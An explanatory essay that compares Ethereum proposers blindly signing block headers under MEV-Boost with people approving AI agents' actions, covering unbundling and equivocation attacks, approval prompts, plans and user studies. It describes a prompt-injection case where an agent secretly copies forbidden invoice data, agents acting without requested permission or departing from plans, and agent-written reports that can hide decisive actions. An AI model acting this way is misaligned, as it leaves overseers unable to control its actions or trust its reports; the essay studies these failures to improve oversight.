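# Blind signing of Ethereum block headers as a model for approving AI agent actions

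## Block proposers, block builders and AI agents that ask for approval

Blind signing means approving content that the signer has not seen or cannot read. Ethereum is a public blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers maintain together with no central operator. Every twelve seconds, one participant gets the right to add a batch of transactions to the ledger, and more than nine times in ten that participant signs for the batch before seeing any of the transactions. People who supervise AI agents do something similar when they click "Allow" under a one-line description of what an agent is about to do, or agree to a plan whose details the agent will decide as it works.

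Ethereum's developers have had to work out when blind signing is safe, whom the signer must trust, and what happens if that trust is misplaced. Their system is therefore a candidate model for approving AI agents' actions. However, the comparison does not seem to have been studied in its own right, and parts of it may well fail.

### Blocks, validators and signatures

The ledger grows in blocks, which are batches of transactions (payments, trades, instructions to programs on the chain) plus some bookkeeping data, including a cryptographic hash of the previous block. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, which is 32 bytes long in Ethereum. The same data always gives the same string, but changing one digit in one transaction gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of data that share a hash. According to ethereum.org's introductory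 page *Blocks*, these hashes protect the chain's history because altering an old block would change every later hash, and everyone running the chain would notice.

Hashes also let people commit to content before revealing it. Someone can publish the hash of a document today and the document itself tomorrow, and anyone can then check that the two match.

A digital signature is a number that the signer computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. The check doesn't show whether the signer read or understood the message.

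Validators, who have each deposited at least 32 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency) as a stake, decide which block comes next. Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, according to ethereum.org's *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, and for each slot the protocol picks one validator more or less at random as the proposer. The proposer signs the block for its slot and sends it to the rest of the network. The protocol picks the proposer two epochs ahead (an epoch is 32 slots, or 6.4 minutes), according to *Block proposal*, another page of the same documentation. A proposer therefore knows when its turn is coming.

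In every slot the protocol also picks a committee of other validators, called attesters, who check the block and vote on it. Flashbots' *Glossary* puts the minimum size of a committee at 128. Each attester confirms that the block follows the right predecessor and comes from the right proposer, then reruns all the transactions to see whether the result matches the one in the block. So many other machines execute every transaction before the network accepts the block, even when the proposer knows nothing about its contents. They check only that the block obeys the rules, so a valid block can still contain a trade in which someone is cheated.

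The protocol enforces its rules through validators' stake. If a validator signs two different blocks for the same slot, which is called equivocation, the protocol destroys some or all of its stake and ejects it. *Proof-of-stake (PoS)* puts the loss at about 1% of the stake for a lone offender, and up to all of it when many validators offend at around the same time. The two signatures are sufficient proof, so nobody has to establish a motive. However, the protocol does not penalize a validator for signing a block without reading it.

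### Why proposers buy their blocks

Proposers don't have to sign blind in this design. They can build blocks themselves from the pending transactions they have received, as expected under the protocol's specifications. Most sign blind instead because it earns them more.

Whoever chooses and orders the transactions in a block can profit from that choice, and the profit available is called maximal extractable value (MEV). The simplest kind is arbitrage. When two exchanges on the chain offer the same token at different prices, a trader can buy on the cheaper one and sell on the other within a single transaction. Ethereum.org's *Maximal extractable value (MEV)* describes a trader who turned 1,000 ETH into 1,045 ETH this way. A more harmful kind is the sandwich. Suppose someone orders 10,000 units of a token, enough to raise its price. Another trader buys just before the order and sells just after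 it, and the original buyer pays more than they otherwise would have. In *Time Moves Faster When There is Nothing You Anticipate*, Öz, Kraner and colleagues (2023) cite an estimate of more than $675 million in MEV up to September 2022, which they treat as a lower bound because the trackers detect only certain patterns of trade.

Hunting for these profits takes specialised software and constant attention, which favours large operators. In *Proposer/block builder separation-friendly fee market designs*, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2021) argued that ordinary staking rewards are fairly egalitarian, because a single validator earns the same rate of return as a powerful pool. With MEV, however, a pool ten times bigger gets ten times as many opportunities and can also spend far more on exploiting each one. Small validators would earn less and join the big pools, leaving a few operators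 in charge of a network that exists to avoid central control.

Buterin's remedy was to split the job in two. Specialists called builders choose and order the transactions, then bid to have their block included. The proposer accepts the highest bid. Because builders compete, they have to hand over much of the profit in their bids, and a hobbyist with one machine at home can accept the same bid as a large exchange. Buterin wanted to remove the need for proposers to build their own blocks, though he didn't object to those who still wanted to.

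The proposer signs blind so that it cannot steal from the builder. A proposer that could read a builder's block before committing to it could copy the profitable transactions into a block of its own and pay the builder nothing, which is called unbundling. Builders who feared this would deal only with large proposers whose reputations they trusted, and small proposers would be shut out again. Buterin wanted any design to meet five requirements: it should protect against unbundling, builders should not need to trust proposers, proposers should not need to trust builders, proposers should not need a powerful machine or technical sophistication, and the rules for agreeing on blocks should stay simple and safe.

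In the first design Buterin sketched, each builder initially publishes only a header, a short record that contains a hash of the block's contents, and an offer of payment. The proposer signs the header with the best offer, and that builder then publishes the rest of the block. Withholding the contents protects the builder directly and the small proposer indirectly. It doesn't help the proposer judge the block, but the proposer doesn't need to, because it only compares the payments offered.

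Ethereum has not yet written this exchange into its own rules. Since September 2022 proposers have relied on MEV-Boost, software from the research organisation Flashbots that adds an intermediary called a relay. The relay holds the builder's payload (the full execution content of the block, including its transactions), shows the proposer only the header, and releases the rest after the proposer signs. Öz, Sui and colleagues (2024) write in *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* that the proposer "blindly signs" the header. Chowdhary (2026) reported in *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation* that an upgrade called Glamsterdam will move the exchange into the protocol, a change known as enshrined proposer-builder separation, or ePBS. Developers plan to activate the upgrade on a test network on 15 December 2026 but have not set a date for the main network, according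 to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

Ethereum currently gets nearly all its blocks through MEV-Boost. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives its share as over 92.5% in December 2025. ethPandaOps' *When Self-Built Blocks Arrive* (2026) found that relays delivered 207,575 of the 222,430 blocks in May 2026, or 93.3%. About four-fifths of the remaining 6.7% came from validators that had registered with a relay but fell back on a block of their own in that slot. Validators with no relay registration accounted for only about 1.3% of all blocks.

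An individual proposer's gain from MEV-Boost is modest in absolute terms. A post on the Ethereum research forum, *Is it worth using MEV-Boost?*, compared blocks from November 2023 to June 2024 and found a median reward of 0.0380 ETH with MEV-Boost and 0.0076 ETH without it. A validator proposes perhaps 2.6 blocks a year, so the difference comes to about 0.08 ETH a year, or 0.25% of the minimum stake. Still, the median reward is five times as large with MEV-Boost, and to get it the proposer has to run one more program and trust a relay.

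Separating proposers from builders has kept MEV from favouring big validators as much as it otherwise would have, but block building has itself become concentrated. In late 2022 no builder had more than a fifth of the market. Zhang and colleagues report that by September 2024 two builders, Titan and Beaverbuild, together had 87.7%. A very large number of proposers now sign headers for blocks that a handful of firms build.

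### Agents, actions and approvals

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a language model, pursues a goal one step at a time. The model chooses a step, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, and uses the result to choose the next step. Suppose a woman asks an agent to get her to Leeds by noon on Friday and to tell her brother when to expect her. The agent looks up trains, buys a ticket and writes to her brother.

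An action is one step an agent takes in the world, such as a command, a file change, a message or a payment. Paying £48 for the ticket is an action, but comparing the 8.15 with the 8.45 is not, because it changes nothing outside the program.

Many agents pause before certain kinds of action and display an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse that one action. Here it might be a box with the words "Pay £48 to the rail company?" and two buttons. The alternative is plan approval, in which the person approves a description of several actions before the agent begins any of them. The woman might see a list: buy a ticket for the 8.15, reserve a seat, email your brother the arrival time, add the trip to your calendar. She agrees once, and the agent works through the list without stopping.

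Either way, she usually approves a summary that leaves out part of the content. "Pay £48 to the rail company" omits that the ticket is non-refundable, and "Email your brother" omits what the email will say. Leaving things out is reasonable, because if she had to read every page of the booking site, she could book the train herself with about the same effort. But a summary can leave out a great deal, especially in software work, where a single action may be a long command and a plan may cover changes to dozens of files.

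The term "blind signing" is familiar from cryptocurrency wallets, the devices and programs that hold a user's secret keys. In *Blind Signing* (2026), a guide by the wallet maker Ledger, the problem arises when the wallet cannot decode a transaction and shows the user a hash or the words "Data Present" instead of a line such as "Swap 100 USDC for ETH". The wallet user has the content but can't read it, whereas an Ethereum proposer receives the content only after signing. A person supervising an AI agent can sign blindly in either way, because the prompt may show only a summary, or it may show the full text of a forty-line command to someone who has never learned to read one.

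A wallet's signature covers one particular set of data, which is already fixed even though the signer can't read it. Ledger's comparison of blind signing to signing a blank cheque is therefore slightly off, because somebody else fills in the amount on a blank cheque afterwards. Binding is the technical guarantee that only the approved content can be carried out under an approval. An approval may or may not have this guarantee, regardless of whether the approver can see the content. For agents, binding may matter more than blindness. For example, a user who approves "Email your brother the arrival time" could be approving a finished draft that the agent will send as it stands, or an email that it has yet to write.

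### Which part corresponds to which

The table pairs each role or object on Ethereum with one in the approval of agent actions. Each pairing is a conjecture that the following sections test, and the last column gives the first reason to doubt it.

| Ethereum | Approval of an agent | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Human approver | A proposer compares prices; an approver has to decide whether the action should happen |
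| Builder | Agent | A builder works for its own profit; an agent is supposed to work for the approver |
| Header | Summary | A header contains a hash of the payload; a summary may be no more than a sentence |
| Payload | Actions | The payload exists before the signature; an agent may choose its actions afterwards |
| Relay | Whatever checks or describes the action | A relay stands between two parties; an agent may describe its own action |
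| Attesters | No obvious counterpart | |

The first row looks like the weakest. Buterin remarked that choosing the highest bid is so simple that a group of validators could do it jointly inside an encrypted computation, with no one exercising any judgement. That is why the proposer can sign without looking at the block's contents. By contrast, people require human approval for an agent's actions because they want someone's judgement before money leaves an account or a file is deleted. The reasons for withholding content also differ. Relays hide payloads so that proposers can't steal from builders, while approval prompts omit details mainly to save the approver's time, and the approver could usually ask to see more.

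The empty cell in the last row may mark the most serious difference. On Ethereum, after the proposer signs, a committee runs the whole payload again and can decline to vote for it. When a person clicks "Allow", the agent normally sends the email to the brother without any further check.

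## How a proposer signs a block it has not seen

Before the protocol picks a validator as proposer, a validator that uses MEV-Boost has its software send the relays a registration. The registration contains a fee recipient, the address where the validator wants its payments, and a preferred gas limit. Gas is Ethereum's unit of computing work, and the gas limit caps how much of it one block's transactions may require. The validator signs the registration with its own key so that nobody else can register in its name and redirect the money. Flashbots' original design document, *MEV-Boost*, required validators to authenticate themselves for this reason.

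Builders receive both settings only as suggestions, according to *Maximal extractable value (MEV)*, a page in the manual for Lighthouse, one of the programs validators run. A validator will still propose a block that departs from them. Earlier blocks limit how far the gas limit can move, so an honest builder shifts it towards the requested value, which is 60 million by default.

### The auction

Each builder assembles a payload from the transactions it has received. It usually names itself as fee recipient, so it collects the users' fees, and adds a final transaction that pays the proposer, as Flashbots' *MEV-Boost Block Proposal* describes. The proposer therefore can't see the transaction that pays it.

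Builders send payloads to relays, then keep sending better ones as new trades arrive. They may submit thousands of bids in a single slot, according to *From PBS to ePBS* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *Becoming Immutable* (2025) counted 220 to 951 candidate blocks per auction, with an average of 539, across 28 auctions at one relay. *Bid cancellations considered harmful* (Neuder, Thiery and Hager, 2023) found that the ultra sound relay received about 400 submissions per slot, only 60 of which beat the highest bid at the time.

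The relay normally checks the payload and then signs a bid containing the header, the amount offered and the relay's public key. Anyone who later sees the bid can tell from the signature which relay made the offer. *Introduction to Optimistic V3 Relays* describes the newest design, in which the builder sends only the header and an address from which the relay can fetch the rest. The relay, like the proposer, may then not have seen the payload it is offering.

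Around the start of its slot, the proposer's copy of MEV-Boost sends a request called getHeader to every relay on its list. Each relay returns its highest bid, and MEV-Boost keeps the best one. Relays accept this request from anyone, and builders use it constantly to find out what bid they have to beat. In 2023 the ultra sound relay received around a million such requests an hour. A relay therefore can't distinguish the proposer's request from the others, so it keeps the auction open until a signed block arrives.

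Neuder and colleagues illustrated the sequence with hypothetical times, shown below. The last row comes from mike (2026), in *ePBS, distilled*.

| Seconds from the start of the slot | Event |
|---|---|
| −8 | Most of the network has the previous block, and builders start on the next one |
| About 0 | Most bids reach the relays |
| 0.3 | The proposer requests headers |
| 1.7 | The proposer sends a signed block to the relay |
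| 2.3 | The relay publishes the full block |
| 4 | Attesters vote |

The proposer decides when to ask for bids. If it waits, builders have more trades to work with and usually bid more, but the finished block has less time to reach the attesters. As Liu and colleagues note, a late block is less likely to become part of the chain, and the proposer earns nothing from a block that is left out.

Some relays also let builders lower their bids while the auction is running. In a one-day sample from April 2023, Neuder and colleagues found that a builder had withdrawn a bid higher than the winning one in 9.5% of the ultra sound relay's slots. A proposer can get around this by requesting headers repeatedly and signing the best one it has received.

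### What the proposer can check

A header has 17 fields. Asymmetric Research's *Corrupt Commitments* lists all of them, and the table below covers the main ones. A "root" is a hash that stands for a whole list or data structure.

| Field | Meaning | Can the proposer check it before signing? |
|---|---|---|
| Parent hash | The block that this one follows | Yes, against its own copy of the chain |
| Timestamp | The time of the slot | Yes |
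| Randomness value | A number that earlier proposers helped to generate, for programs on the chain to use | Yes |
| Withdrawals root | Payouts of stake that are due to validators | Yes, by hashing the list it expects |
| Gas limit | The cap on computing work | Yes, against the permitted range and its own request |
| Block number and base fee | Position in the chain, and the minimum price of gas | Yes, both follow from the previous block |
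| Fee recipient | The address that collects users' fees | It can read the address, but this is often the builder's |
| Transactions root | The list of transactions | No |
| State root, receipts root and gas used | The results of running the transactions | No |

*Paths to hardening PBS*, a post on the Ethereum research forum, identifies which of the protocol's checks need the full payload. The header contains the parent hash, randomness value and timestamp, and its withdrawals root is enough to check the withdrawals. The remaining check, running the transactions, requires the transactions themselves.

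A proposer can check that a block is for the right slot and follows the right predecessor, but it can't tell what the transactions do or whether they are valid.

The proposer chooses the highest bid without being able to verify the amount offered. That amount is in the relay's bid, outside the header, and the transaction that pays it is in the hidden payload. The original *MEV-Boost* design listed three ways for a relay to supply a bad payload: the payload can break the rules, it can be worth less than the relay stated, or the relay can fail to reveal it. The proposer can't rule out any of these from the header.

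The payload is one part of a larger block. The proposer assembles the rest itself, including attesters' votes on earlier blocks, evidence of offences by other validators, and validators' requests to leave. The blinded block contains all of this in full, with the header in place of the payload.

### Choosing between an outside block and a local one

Lighthouse requests a local block and an outside block at the same time. The validator's own software builds the local block from pending transactions it has received, and can run every one of them. If one request fails, Lighthouse uses the block from the other. If both succeed, it normally uses the more profitable block.

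The operator can tilt this comparison with a setting called the builder boost factor, a percentage by which Lighthouse multiplies the outside bid before comparing. If *b* is the best outside bid, *l* the value of the local block and *f* the factor, Lighthouse picks the outside block when

(*f* / 100) × *b* > *l*.

With a factor of 50, the outside block has to be worth more than twice as much as the local one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a proposer receives these offers:

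| Block | Stated value | Value after a boost factor of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Relay A's bid | 0.048 ETH | MEV-Boost drops it |
| Relay B's bid | 0.060 ETH | 0.030 ETH |
| Local block | 0.034 ETH | 0.034 ETH |

MEV-Boost passes on only Relay B's bid, the higher of the two. Lighthouse halves that bid to 0.030 ETH, which is less than the local block's 0.034 ETH, so the validator signs the local block. It earns 0.026 ETH less than Relay B offered, but it has the full contents of the block it signs and doesn't depend on a relay to publish it. If Relay B had bid 0.070 ETH, the adjusted value would have been 0.035 ETH and the validator would have signed blind.

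The factor in effect sets how much extra reward an operator requires to sign blind, though an operator might have other reasons for favouring local blocks. This requirement would seldom change which block is chosen, because the median reward with MEV-Boost is five times the median without it. Even counted at half its value, the median MEV-Boost reward is two and a half times the median without it.

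Lighthouse also stops asking for outside blocks when the chain looks unhealthy, for example when too many recent slots have no block. A faulty relay that many proposers use could cause a run of empty slots, and an upcoming proposer might not notice in time. The Lighthouse manual calls this safeguard a circuit breaker.

No person looks at the header before the software signs it. The operator exercises judgement when choosing the relays and the boost factor, perhaps months earlier, and those settings then apply to every block the validator proposes. For each block, the software compares two numbers and signs within a second or two.

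### Signature and publication

After choosing an outside block, the proposer signs the blinded version and returns it to the relay. The relay checks the signature, replaces the header with the payload and broadcasts the complete block. The blinded and full versions have the same hash, so one signature is valid for both.

Relays have changed this last exchange twice. Originally, the relay sent the payload back to the proposer before publishing it. In April 2023, a proposer exploited this order and a missing check to take more than $20 million from traders. *Equivocation attacks in mev-boost and ePBS* (D'Amato and Neuder, 2023) explains that relays then began to publish the payload first. The proposer still got a copy, but after a delay, which Asymmetric Research puts at one second.

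In the newer version of the call, the relay publishes the block and returns no payload. *feat* (bharath-123, 2025), the change that added this version to Flashbots' relay software in September 2025, gives saving the proposer's network bandwidth as the reason and doesn't mention security. The proposer no longer gets a private copy of the transactions, but it still sees them on the public network.

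According to the release notes for Flashbots' *v1.10 alpha6*, MEV-Boost still tries the older call if the new one fails, because a relay that lacks the new call could otherwise cause a proposer to miss its slot.

With the newer call, a proposer that has signed can't publish the block itself if the relay fails to, because it never receives the transactions. MEV-Boost partly addresses this by continuing to send the signed blinded block to other relays in the background after the first has accepted it, according to Flashbots' notes for a later release. This helps only if another relay has the same payload, but that is common. *Becoming Immutable* reports that builders had sent 85% of one relay's blocks to at least one other relay.

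If no relay publishes the block, the slot is almost certainly lost. According to the forum post *Potential Risk*, MEV-Boost waits up to four seconds for an answer and then reports an error, and the validator falls back on its local block. But this fallback is safe only if the failure happens before the proposer signs. Signing a second block for the same slot would be equivocation, even if the proposer meant no harm.

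### Why builders hide the transactions

The simplest theft that secrecy prevents is copying the builder's trades. Suppose, for illustration, that a block contains an arbitrage worth 2 ETH and the builder offers the proposer 1.8 ETH for the slot. A proposer that could see the block could make the same trades itself and keep the full 2 ETH.

Unbundling can be much more profitable than copying. Builders get many of their transactions from searchers, who are traders that look for MEV. Searchers send in bundles, which are sets of transactions meant to run together in a fixed order. A bundle for a sandwich contains the searcher's purchase, the victim's order and the searcher's sale. But each transaction has its own signature and is valid by itself, so anyone who can read the bundle can keep the purchase and leave out the sale.

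Say a searcher's sandwich bundle spends 100 ETH on a token, hoping to make 1 ETH. A proposer who takes the bundle apart can buy the token first, let the searcher's purchase drive up the price, and then sell, leaving the searcher with tokens whose price has fallen back. The proposer can take a good part of the 100 ETH this way, while copying the sandwich could gain only about 1 ETH.

Hiding the payload prevents both, as long as the proposer has to commit before seeing it. It also protects people who sent their transactions to a builder privately to avoid being sandwiched. *PROF* (Babel, Jean-Louis and colleagues, 2024) lists private transactions and builders' trading strategies among the things a relay keeps from a malicious proposer. But the proposer still learns the transactions a second or two later, when there may be time to act on them. The original *MEV-Boost* design was therefore too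 optimistic in stating that leaving transactions out of the header eliminates the risk of validators trading ahead of users.

### Why the penalty may not be enough

After the relay publishes the block, a dishonest proposer can use its transactions to build a second block and sign that too. As Babel and colleagues point out, the first signature commits the proposer only through the penalty for equivocation, which means signing two different blocks for the same slot.

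The penalty is small compared with what a proposer could sometimes steal. Sproul's *Unbundling attacks on MEV relays using RPC* put it at about 1 ETH in May 2023, or 3% of the minimum stake. Ethereum's documentation gives 1%, which would be smaller still. In the discussion under *Why enshrine Proposer-Builder Separation?*, one participant conceded that the penalty might be much less than the MEV involved.

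A rough calculation shows when equivocation pays. Let *V* be what the second block would earn the proposer, *b* the bid it would receive from the first, *s* the total cost of being caught, and *p* the chance that the second block wins. If the first block wins whenever the second doesn't, the proposer expects *pV* + (1 − *p*)*b* − *s* from cheating and *b* from honesty. Cheating pays when

*p* × (*V* − *b*) > *s*.

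A thief who replaces the first block gives up the bid inside it, *b*. When builders compete hard, *b* is close to the full value of the block, so merely copying it gains little. Unbundling can gain more, because *V* can then include money that searchers never meant to give up. If *V* − *b* is 50 ETH and *s* is 1 ETH, cheating is profitable at any chance of success above 2%.

Large opportunities are rare, but a proposer can wait for one. In the first half of 2026, the best-paid 0.1% of slots accounted for about a quarter of all MEV payments to proposers, according to mike, and the best slot paid 568 ETH. These payments don't measure what anyone could have stolen. Still, a penalty of about 1 ETH would do little to protect the most valuable blocks unless *p* is very low.

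The relay lowers *p* by publishing first, so the first block is already spreading across the network when the second appears. Publication also makes the penalty enforceable, because the proof of equivocation consists of two signed blocks. If the relay handed over the payload and published nothing, a thief could show the network only the second block, and only the relay would hold the evidence against the thief.

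According to D'Amato and Neuder, the thief still has to read the published block, build a conflicting one, and spread it fast enough to win most of the attesters' votes. In the hypothetical timeline above, the thief has 1.7 seconds between publication and the vote. The task is easier for a thief who also controls the next slot. Ethereum gives a timely new block extra weight, equal to 40% of a slot's votes, to settle close contests. The thief could use this weight by building on the stolen block, and might then need only 30% of the votes in the first slot.

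Sproul described another way for a thief to improve the odds. Validators' software normally ignores a second block for the same slot, but some programs would fetch an unfamiliar block if they saw a vote for it. A thief could publish a vote for the second block, wait for other machines to request it, and gain the extra weight given to the latest block. The thief would have needed about 380 validators, with a combined stake of around $22.5 million at the time, for an even chance that one of them had the most useful voting role in the right slot.

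Lighthouse's developers released a fix in April 2023, and by 10 May most Lighthouse validators had installed it. Sproul also proposed giving the extra weight only to the first block that arrives. The success of unbundling would then depend on which of two blocks reached the attesters first. Sproul thought this was probably the best outcome possible on Ethereum.

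## What people see when they approve an agent's action or plan

A proposer's software always receives the same 17 fields in a header, so an operator can know in advance what will be missing. AI agents have no such standard. What a user sees depends on the product, its settings, when it asks for consent, and often the agent's wording. The product may ask before each action, before the work starts, or after the agent has finished.

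### Prompts, plans and reports

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, offers all three. In its Manual mode, it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. The agent writes the command, and the surrounding program displays it with the buttons. The user therefore often sees the exact text of the action but not its context. For example, if the command runs a script called cleanup.py, its effects depend on the script's contents, which may not appear in the prompt.

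Products differ in which actions they ask users to approve. In Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, developers label each type of action in advance as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file is labelled always irreversible and needs the user's approval every time, while scrolling is labelled never irreversible and doesn't need approval (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). For actions that may be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask.

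Some products act without asking when the user might expect a prompt. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. In chat mode, OpenAI's ChatGPT asked about every action that had a permission attached, and they found no way to approve any in advance. But in agent mode, where ChatGPT controls a remote browser, they couldn't set permissions at all, and it opened Gmail without asking. Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although they had set that permission to "Needs approval". A language model had apparently approved the draft for them.

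When a user is asked to approve a plan, the agent has written all of the plan's text. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and runs commands to explore the project, then proposes changes. It normally can't edit the project's code until the user accepts. The user can rewrite the plan, ask for a different one, or approve it. When approving, the user also chooses how closely to supervise the work, with options that include consenting to each edit or having software do the checking.

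A plan can be very short. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a spreadsheet of the latest research papers on agents that operate computers. Magentic-UI's plan has two steps: first search a paper archive for "computer-use" and collect the details, then put them in a file. It doesn't specify how many papers to include or how recent they must be. The designers chose plain sentences over program code because users can understand and edit them more easily.

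Plans also omit whatever the agent has failed to find out. One of the ten software practitioners interviewed for *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) described a plan that relied on a connection the company's network didn't allow. The restriction was documented deep in another team's wiki, so a reviewer could have read the whole plan without finding the mistake.

The third form is a report on finished work. Claude Code has a mode that lets the agent edit files without asking, and the user looks through the changes later. Magentic-UI displays a final answer and collapses the actions behind each completed step, though the user can expand them. In software projects the report is often a pull request, a set of proposed code changes with a title and description. The agent has already written the code, but it doesn't become part of the project until a maintainer accepts it.

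Here too the agent usually writes the account of its own work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) identifies two risks: a concise result can hide the point at which the decisive action occurred, and the system that acted may also supply the explanation and the assurance that all went well. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that drops incomplete records from a dataset, which changes the population the analysis describes. That may be a sensible choice, but someone who reads only the conclusion won't know the agent made it.

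### Why approvers see so little

These omissions, unlike the secrecy of a payload, mostly reflect the user's limited time and attention. Six of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed skimmed plans, limited their reading time or simply passed through the review. One never read more than a page before accepting. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. This can be reasonable, as when one participant spent less than five minutes on a plan and then checked the resulting code line by line. But another participant skipped a section that would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

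*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experienced developers sometimes treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later behaviour, even though agents often depart from their plans.

A better layout can encourage more careful reading. Felder and colleagues built a system that divides a plan into sections, which the user can question or edit separately. They compared it with the plan modes of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in a study with 16 developers. With the new system, the developers commented more on what the software should do and how to test it, and they reported greater control, but they also took longer.

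An agent's user can often learn more by making an effort, and has to decide each time whether it's worthwhile. An Ethereum proposer doesn't face this trade-off, because extra time wouldn't let it read the payload.

### How a permitted action can break the user's instructions

Sometimes a user cannot see the problem by examining the action alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only".

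While reading the files, the agent finds a note from a vendor that contains hidden instructions. This is a prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants commands in material that an agent will read. The agent follows the instructions and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. A few steps later, it asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

Nothing in that request looks wrong. The agent is allowed to send email, the user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. To spot a problem, the user has to connect the file with the rows that went into it, and those rows with the restriction set at the start of the task. An approval prompt for the last step shows the file but not the rows or the restriction.

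More exact details in the prompt wouldn't solve this. If the prompt included a hash of report.csv, as a header includes hashes of a payload's contents, the user could be sure which file the agent would send but not where its rows came from. Opening the file would help in this case, because raw rows look different from totals. It would help less if the forbidden data had changed form while passing through several intermediate files.

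### What happens when people see more

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the display matters. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. After two practice rounds, each participant approved or refused 12 requests from an agent, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, and some came at the end of workflows of up to 12 steps. Half of the requests were harmless and half broke the user's restrictions.

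The first interface showed a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a complete chronological log of events.

The fourth interface contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence of the action. In the invoice case, it quoted the user's restriction, then stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The reviewer could open the events behind this statement, but had to judge whether the action broke the restriction. The facts came from a separate monitor that recorded the agent's tool calls, so the reviewer didn't have to trust the agent's own account.

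| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The rate of unsafe approvals was 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the short description, but the median decision time more than doubled.

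The benefit of reorganising the facts is less certain. Participants approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the consequence display. After adjusting for the type of task and other differences, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points. But the 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true effect under their statistical model, ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it includes zero. The estimated time saving was about 5.4 seconds, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds.

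The consequence display also did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, one of the hardest kinds of case. Participants approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with each interface. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data moved through several files.

People also refused more harmless requests with the consequence display, 14.2% compared with 8.3% when they saw only a short description. Suppose someone handles 100 requests a day and one of them is unsafe. At the study's rates, the consequence display would stop about 0.3 more unsafe actions a day than the short description, but it would also block about six more harmless ones and increase the time spent on decisions from about 27 minutes to 55. The extra time and mistaken refusals could be worthwhile if the agent can empty a bank account, but hardly if it is tidying a folder of photographs.

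These figures may overstate how well human reviewers perform, because the participants' only task was to judge requests, half of which were bad. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that people who rarely encounter violations may behave differently.

### When people see the command and approve it anyway

Under more ordinary conditions, users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic published the figure that August, when it announced that Claude Code would by default stop asking for approval of each action.

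This doesn't show they were careless. Most prompts probably concerned routine, safe commands, as Anthropic noted, and a careful reader would have approved those too. But other figures suggest many users found the prompts a nuisance. About 62% had either used a mode that skips permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands (text instructions to the operating system), and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

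Users treated plans differently, rejecting 39% of them. This may be partly because a plan arrives once, at a natural pause, and concerns what the user wants. Many rejections may have been requests for a different design rather than signs that the user had found a danger, since users decline a plan in Claude Code by continuing to plan and telling the agent what to change. Felder and colleagues cite another system, in which engineers approved 82% of plans.

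To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. (The program never ran it.)

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. An automated classifier, a second AI model that reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and would have allowed six that testers refused.

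These testers could see the command itself, so they weren't signing blind as a proposer does or depending on the agent's summary. Most still clicked "yes", which shows that displaying an action's content clearly doesn't ensure that anyone inspects it.

Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study refused 56.7% of unsafe requests when they saw only the exact arguments, although in many cases the danger lay in earlier steps that this interface didn't show. Anthropic's testers did far worse on an easier problem. The two groups differed in many ways, but the most likely explanation is that Hossain's participants were looking for bad requests, while Anthropic's testers were trying to finish some code.

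Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habit is the most obvious explanation. One of Felder and colleagues' interviewees said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Another possible explanation is that people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

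Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was replacing the prompts with its own classifier. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than real users. The head-to-head comparison covered only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often each side would have stopped a safe one. Still, the true figure would have to be much higher than 13.6% for the prompts to be a reliable safeguard.

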